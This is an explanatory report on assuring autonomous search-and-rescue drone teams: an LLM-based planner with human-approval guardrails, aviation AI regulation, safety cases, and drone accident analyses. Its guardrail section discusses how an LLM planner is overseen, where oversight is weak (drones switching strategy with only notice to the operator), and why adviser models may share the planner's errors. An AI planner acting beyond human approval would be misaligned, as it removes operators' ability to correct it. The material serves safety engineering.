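CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies: following trails, checking shelters, searching waterways, following the contours of the land, and covering a region systematically. When a drone finds a clue, the language model rates the clue's relevance and its confidence in its interpretation. It draws on 73 pieces of search-and-rescue guidance and suggests a plan. The system then multiplies the probability of the matching strategy by up to 1.8 and rescales all five probabilities to add to 100%.

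In one of the paper's examples, region search has a probability of 65% and waterways 12%. A red hat in the lake, with every rating high, would raise waterways to:

0.12 × 1.8 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.12) = 19.7%

Region search would still lead, with 59%. Waterways would move ahead only after three such clues, so one misread object cannot redirect the search without human approval. The researchers call limits like this cognitive guardrails.

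| Guardrail | What it does | Does it depend on a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the current strategy | Drones need approval to leave a clearly favoured strategy | Partly, because the model rates the clues |
| Cost and benefit | Cheap detours go ahead; expensive ones wait for approval | Partly |
| Advisers on safety, ethics and regulation | Unresolved disagreements go to the operator | Yes |
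| Human review | The operator approves flagged plans and can step in at any time | Partly, because the model helps decide what to flag |
| Safety envelope | No plan may break limits on height, range, no-fly areas or battery reserve | No |

The safety envelope is the most convincing of these, because it works the same way however badly the model reasons. The advisers are weaker protection because they are also language models and may share the planner's mistakes, although each consults its own set of standards.

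The first guardrail oddly gives the language model the most freedom when the evidence is weakest. If four strategies have nearly equal probabilities, the drones may switch among them and only have to notify the operator. There is a case for this, since no strategy is clearly better and constant requests for approval would overload the crew.

The experiments used seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three real landscapes. In the main example, seven simulated drones looked for a girl near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. The system treated a doll as relevant and spectacles as irrelevant. It also sent a drone to inspect a red object in a tree, which was a false lead. After another drone found a red hat by the shore, the operator approved a water search, and a drone found the girl beside the lake.

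The researchers report that CAIRN behaved as they expected, but they give no success rate and no comparison with an ordinary grid search. They chose many of the probabilities themselves and placed the clues along routes the lost person might have taken. The simulation left out take-off and collision avoidance. The simulation is good evidence that the parts work together, but weak evidence that CAIRN finds people sooner. The researchers planned to have it on real drones by autumn 2025.

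Each stage that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take two and a half to almost four minutes. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 2 km in that time. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a service would still need to measure how consistent they are. Testing this by asking about each of the 20 clues 30 times would take 600 queries, or seven and a half hours at 45 seconds each.

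### What regulators ask of machine learning

In Europe, EASA is writing general rules first and will apply them to particular kinds of aviation later. The first proposal, on "AI trustworthiness", is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments from the drone industry as well as crewed aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal, which will cover individual kinds of aviation.

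EASA sorts AI into three levels: assistance to humans, teamwork between humans and AI, and advanced automation. A detector that marks possible people on the pilot's screen would probably be at the first level, and a planner that submits its plans for approval at the second. Drones that change strategy and only notify the operator come closer to the third. EASA's technical guidance did not begin to cover that level until June 2026.

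The central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this includes using separate test data that reflect real operations and setting a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Developers must also show that converting the model for the onboard computer did not degrade it. EASA adds that the evidence must apply to a declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the search detector, this might be daylight, no snow and heights of up to 60 metres.

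EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take them into account when it makes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) adopted an amendment that, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, extends this duty to seven more articles of aviation law and leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge. Software that only looks for missing people may not count as a safety component.

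Engineers from industry, universities and regulators have worked since 2019 on a shared standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) includes uncrewed aircraft in its scope. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B. A person detector could fit within these limits, but a planner built on a general language model probably would not.

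The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap starts with individual projects and leaves general rules until later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would be enough for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to airline pilots. The roadmap recommends starting in low-risk areas, including drones, but does not set detailed certification requirements.

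The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers work rather than on how well the finished model performs. It has proposed six properties to measure. A rescue service could turn them into questions for its supplier:

| Property | Question about a person detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its boxes and labels match those that people drew? |
| Behaviour | What does it do in conditions it was not designed for, such as snow? |
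| Expected error | What share of people does it miss per pass, for each posture and type of cover? |
| Confidence | How many different people and places support that figure? |
| Sensitivity | How much worse does it get with blur, glare or an extra 10 metres of height? |
| Data completeness | Which combinations of posture, ground and light have no images? |

The service will have to ask these questions itself, because regulators are writing these rules for certification processes that most small drones never go through. An American county that flies public aircraft under a waiver needs no approval for its detector, and a European fire brigade may be outside EASA's rules altogether.

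### Errors that fail the missing person

Some errors in learned software endanger people near the drone. A network that chooses emergency landing sites might mistake a person in grey clothing for bare rock. A planner might send a drone into the valley where the helicopter is operating. Aviation rules address this kind of harm, and a safety envelope or a monitor can often prevent it.

Other errors harm only the person the drones are looking for. The detector may miss that person, or the planner may send the drones to the wrong valley. Every flight still stays within its limits and lands safely, so neither SORA nor the safety envelope detects the error.

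The second kind of error may cause more deaths. At SORA's limit of one death per million flight hours, 12 aircraft-hours carry a risk of about 1 in 80,000 of killing someone on the ground. Suppose a flaw in the detector lowers the chance of finding a living person from 90% to 80%, and one in ten of the people missed for this reason dies. The flaw then adds a 1 in 100 risk of death to every search with a survivor in the area, more than 800 times the risk from the flights.

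Aviation authorities have reasons to leave this risk aside. They know how to judge aircraft but not search tactics, and people under the flight path have not agreed to take any risk. Demanding proof of a high detection rate could also delay the use of a drone that finds more people than a search on foot. A fair test would compare the drones with the search that would take place without them.

A poor detector can be worse than none if the crew trusts it, because people might not go back to a strip once the map marks it as searched. The service should record a measured chance of detection for each strip instead of just marking it as searched. If the software finds 20 of 29 volunteers hidden in open woodland, the map should show about 70% for one pass over similar ground. The incident commander can then decide whether to send a ground team there next.

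## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid after software updates

By now the rescue service has test logs, flight records, pilot trials and a list of known defects. The safety case sets out why this evidence shows that the six-drone search is acceptably safe, so the regulator does not have to work it out from the files. Its parts have standard names.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
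| Claim | A statement that the service wants others to accept | The pilot can take control of any of the six drones at any time |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Drone model, software versions, settings, terrain, wind |
| Strategy | The way the argument divides the claim | Follow the command from the pilot's hand to the motors |
| Sub-claim | A smaller statement that supports the claim | The mission software gives up control in every state |
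| Evidence | A test result, analysis or record | Logs of simulated and real takeovers |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning between them | The tests used an older version of the software |

Engineers often draw these parts as linked boxes, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-drone example of a defeater. A claim that the drone can fly safely in the current wind may fail if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

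### A safety case for taking control

The claim in the table is false as written because "at any time" includes the minutes when a drone is behind a ridge without a radio link. A more accurate claim would be that whenever a drone has a working link, the pilot can take control within one second of moving the switch. Drones that have lost their link need a separate claim, supported by tests of the failsafes.

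The context could be six drones of one model with fixed software versions and settings, winds of up to 7 metres per second, and one pilot for every three drones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The command reaches the drone the pilot selected | Takeovers of each of six simulated drones in turn | Another drone responds, or none does |
| The autopilot accepts a manual mode | Takeovers with and without a satellite signal | PX4 refuses Position mode, and the screen names no mode that works |
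| The mission software gives up control | Takeovers in every mission state and autopilot mode, at varied moments | It ignores one takeover, as Drone Response did early in take-off |
| The drone stays steady during the change | Takeovers with the throttle low, centred and high, repeated outdoors | The drone leaves its height band |
| The pilot acts correctly | Surprise faults while the pilot supervises three drones | The pilot takes over the wrong drone, or acts too late |

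The claim covers every state, so it is false if a drone ignores one takeover attempt, even if 1,000 others succeeded. The service would then have to correct the software or narrow the claim.

Other defeaters make the test results less relevant, even if the results are correct. If the drones now run version 4.2, perfect test results from version 4.1 may no longer support the claim. The pilot also takes over only one drone at a time in the tests, so the results don't show what happens when two drones need the pilot at once. The argument has to cover what keeps one drone safe while the pilot is steering the other.

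Gohar and colleagues propose recording each doubt on a card that answers six questions. A card for the take-off fault might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The mission software ignores takeovers in STABILIZED mode; automated tests found the fault |
| When? | Version 4.1, during simulated take-offs |
| Who? | A test engineer found it; a pilot from outside the software team reviewed it |
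| Why does it matter? | The pilot could not stop a drone that was drifting towards someone near the launch site |
| Where? | Mission software, in the first seconds of each take-off |
| How will the team deal with it? | Correct the software and retest both modes; keep people away from the pads until then; reopen the card if the take-off sequence changes |

The instruction to reopen the card is especially useful because future developers can see which change could raise the doubt again. The researchers derived 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers and tried the format on two case studies. They have not yet tested it with users, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

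### Reusing one argument for many flights

Wind, terrain and crew differ in every search, but a rescue service cannot write a new safety case while someone is missing. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes one general argument with blanks for the details of each flight. A traffic service would fill in the blanks when a pilot asks to enter its airspace, then check each value against a limit. The paper's model has 51 features, such as the pilot's experience, the purpose of the flight and the weather, which combine into 288,202 variants.

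They demonstrated the method on two drones:

| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DEERC D20 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned flight and maximum | 16 of 34 minutes | 5 of about 10 minutes |
| Gusts and wind limit | 6 and 10 metres per second | 8 and 3 metres per second |
| Result | Pass | Fail, because of wind |

The D20's manual tells users not to fly in wind but gives no wind limit, so the researchers assumed a limit of 3 metres per second. This is a sensible way to treat missing information, because it restricts the flight until someone supplies better evidence.

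The two examples show how the method works but not how often its decisions are right. They cover only the pilot and the weather, and the automated tool was still future work. A certified pilot with enough flight hours would pass without a weather check, on the assumption that such pilots check the weather themselves. Published limits can also stop applying during a flight. The British police drone that hit a house in 2020 could have passed a wind check before take-off, because its software reduced its top speed only after a battery disconnected.

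For the six-drone search, the template would need blanks for the number of drones, the software versions and both lost-signal timers. It would also need a more thorough review than a single-use argument, because if it left out takeovers during take-off, for example, every safety case built from it would have the same gap.

### Arguments about a whole swarm

Six drones can each meet their own requirements and still converge on one landing point. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for assuring emergent behaviour, which arises from how robots interact and which nobody programmed into any one of them. The process adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, behaviour design, verification and deployment, and each adds a part to the safety case.

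The example is a swarm of small robots that store and fetch coats at public events. The requirements apply to the swarm as a whole and cover normal operation, partial failure and the worst acceptable outcome. For instance, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any time, because they could block people's way.

A search team could copy this structure but not the numbers. Several requirements assume that communication has failed in 10% of the swarm, which is less than one drone in a team of six. The team should write separate requirements for losing the link to one drone and losing the links to all six. Coat robots can also stop when something goes wrong, but a drone has to keep flying or find somewhere to land.

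Some of the numbers would be impossible to check. One requirement is that such communication faults increase serious collisions by less than 0.1%. If the swarm normally had one serious collision a day, the limit would be one extra collision in 1,000 days.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet worked through the whole AERoS process for any swarm. A later verification study, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), took its requirements from AERoS. A safety engineer reviewed them, and the team simulated all but one in a copy of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory. The most useful idea for a rescue service may be the log of expected differences between testing and real use. An entry could note that geofences triggered earlier outdoors than in simulation.

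### The problem of confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for this reason and wants analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe. A well-known example is the safety case for the British military's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

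In the drone search, the supplier and the emergency service have similar incentives, since the supplier wants a sale and the service wants permission to fly. Before the SaFUZZ tests, Drone Response's developers could have cited hundreds of real flights as evidence that takeovers worked.

Supporters of safety cases reply that recording defeaters makes searching for contrary evidence part of the job. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under the Assurance 2.0 method, a safety case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. This rule helps only with doubts that somebody has raised. To find more, reviewers can use the seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which include logical fallacies, or ask language models for suggestions, as in *CoDefeater*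 (2024).

A long list of answered doubts, or defeaters, can also create false confidence if most of them were trivial. Gohar and colleagues warn that developers can game an audit when they don't have to explain how they found and resolved defeaters.

Safety cases have an advantage over a checklist and a signed letter, because a written argument exposes its assumptions to criticism. But the replies to Leveson are convincing only if the person criticising the safety case has no stake in the approval. The service could pay an outside tester to spend two days trying to disprove the takeover claim before reading the supplier's argument. It could also plant a few errors in a copy of the safety case and count how many the reviewer finds.

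### How an update can undo the argument

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during test flights at the company's range in Oregon. Their motors shut off in mid-air, one drone's at 217 feet and the other's, four minutes later, at 183 feet. No one was injured. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, explains that faulty readings from the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) made the software treat the drones as having landed and stop the propellers.

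The NTSB's probable cause for accident WPR25LA063, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain and, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update made the sensors more susceptible to it. However, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the final NTSB report found no rain in the area that day. Since the update was the cause either way, a service with a similar sensor should test each update in both wet and dry conditions.

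Unlike the MK30, the earlier MK27 also had two squat switches, metal prongs that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the software registered a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone should not have stopped the motors.

Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accidents. It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the company now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent false readings from causing crashes. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

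Amazon is right that nobody has shown the switches would have saved these two drones. But removing the switches changed the argument that the motors stop only on the ground. The MK27's design supported that claim with two kinds of sensor. Without the switches, the claim depended more on correct height readings, so any later change to the lidar software needed more testing. Engineers who assess each change separately can miss this.

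A British accident shows more clearly how an update can invalidate an earlier safety argument. On 25 March 2025, a 38.9 kg Phoenix Wings Orca was practising for a demonstration flight to a hospital site in Coventry. According to the AAIB (2025), the safety pilot waiting there had a controller with a switch that could disarm the aircraft, cutting power to its motors. The switch was in the disarm position when the Orca came into radio range, so the motors stopped almost immediately. The aircraft fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public but hit nobody.

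The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the software to ignore a disarm signal until the switch had moved to "arm" and back. In November 2024 it added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove glitches from the controller's signal, but the filter defeated this protection. The manufacturer had not repeated the relevant test before releasing the update.

The Orca had made 119 flights without an accident. The manufacturer told the AAIB that no other operator used a safety pilot's controller, so flights elsewhere could not have revealed the fault. One switch could disarm the Orca, disabling both its motors and its parachute, so a safety case that treated them as independent would have been wrong.

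### Two drones and one crane

Two drones can also fail for the same reason when their software is working as intended. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30s on commercial delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The times below come from the NTSB accounts in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
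| 07:30 to 08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:49:03 | Data from one drone stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | Another drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with that drone ends, after a descent from about 200 to 60 feet |

The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet, and the planned flights were at about 200 feet, so even a drone exactly on its route would have had almost no clearance.

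After an internal review, Amazon said it was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. According to FLYING, the pilots' association AOPA argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. Both could be right, since the drones may have worked as designed while the operation relied on a survey almost three hours old.

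The NTSB's record of the later strike, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025), is listed as a factual report and gives no probable cause. But more than seven minutes passed between the loss of data from one drone and the departure of the other, so a rule to stop launches after any unexplained loss of contact could have prevented the second collision. A rescue service needs the same rule, because a temporary radio mast or a helicopter can appear in the search area after the crew has surveyed it.

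### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose each search drone fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that a given pair fails in the same hour is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that affects both drones, the chance is about:

1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The double failure is now 1,000 times as likely. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The difference is even greater for six drones if a shared cause affects them all.

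| Failure within the same hour | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| A given pair | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| At least two of the six | 1 in 6.7 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All six | 1 in 10²⁴ | About 1 in 100,000 |

Better motors would not reduce the shared failures. Even if the supplier eliminated every independent failure, making each drone ten times as reliable, the chance of losing all six in a given hour would still be 1 in 100,000.

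The figure of one tenth is an assumption. A programming error could affect all six drones when they run the same software in the same weather. The MK30 shutdowns were very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if those drones had failed independently as often as once in 100 hours, the chance of a given drone failing within four minutes of another would have been about 1 in 1,500. A service should assume that two similar failures on the same day have a shared cause until it can show otherwise.

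Flight hours cannot establish a low rate of shared failures. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour would take 300,000 hours with all six drones in the air and no shared failure. The safety case therefore has to identify what the drones share and explain how the service limits the effects of a shared failure.

| Shared item | Possible failure | Way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
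| Software version | An update stops the motors when a height reading is wrong | Leave three drones on the previous version at first |
| Radio link | All six drones fly home together | Separate return heights, routes and landing points |
| Obstacle survey | Several drones hit a new mast | Repeat the survey; stop launches after an unexplained loss |
| Settings file | Every drone has the same wrong timer | A second person checks the values on each drone |

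Running two versions protects only against errors that the update introduced, because any older faults are in both versions. The drones also exchange messages, so the team has to test the two versions together before mixing them in a search.

### What to do after a change

Suppose the supplier wants to add a filter like the Orca's to the switch that pilots use to take control of the search drones. An engineer starts with an impact analysis, looking up every sub-claim and defeater card that depends on the switch signal and checking whether the change could affect it. If the slowest takeover in earlier tests took 0.9 seconds, a 0.2-second delay from the filter would raise that to 1.1 seconds and defeat the one-second claim. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would also travel another 2 metres before the pilot had control.

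Engineers can misjudge what a change affects, so the choice of simulated tests should not depend on their analysis. Running the 105 combinations of command and state, then the 210 combinations of drone states, takes about seven hours on one computer. The service can require the supplier to run all of them overnight after every update, along with a test for each previously found fault. Engineers then use the impact analysis mainly to choose which tests to repeat outdoors, where each flight costs more.

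The release should begin with one drone over a closed field. If a fault appears at random in one flight out of 20, 59 ten-minute flights, or about ten hours of flying, give a 95% chance of seeing it. The flights should include wet grass, light rain and dust if the drones may encounter them in service. Amazon found that dust near Phoenix could interfere with its drones' height readings. After these flights, the service can update three drones, fly practice searches with both versions, and update the rest if no new problem appears.

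Once the update is in use, every report of a problem should include the software version, the settings and the conditions. The emergency service should send these reports to the supplier and to other services that use the same system. It also needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates, because a regulator that accepted the manufacturer's declaration may not examine the new version.

An operator should reopen the relevant part of the safety case after repeated events, even if each did little damage. An Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that a year later an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The causes may differ, but an operator with both events on record should re-examine its claim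 that the drones avoid cables.

The service should decide in advance what will ground the fleet, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a search.

| Event | Immediate action | Condition for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| Motors stop in flight, or a drone ignores a takeover | Ground every drone with that software version | The team reproduces the fault, corrects it and passes the full set of tests |
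| Unexplained loss of contact | Stop launches and keep the other drones away from the last known position | The crew finds the cause or rules out a danger to the others |
| Two similar failures in one day | Ground all six drones | The team identifies the shared cause |
| Software or settings differ from the approved list | Ground the affected drone | A second person confirms the correct version and values |

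After the Orca accident, the operator grounded all aircraft of that type until it had revalidated the aircraft with the changed software. It also added a check that the two pilots' switches matched.

Ordering all six airborne drones home at once could cause a collision, so the crew should bring them back one at a time unless waiting in the air is more dangerous. The service should also keep the previous software version and its settings ready to reinstall. If the fault came from the update, the crew can reinstall the old version and confirm that every drone is running it with the old timer values. The drones can then return to work under the earlier safety case while the supplier corrects the fault.
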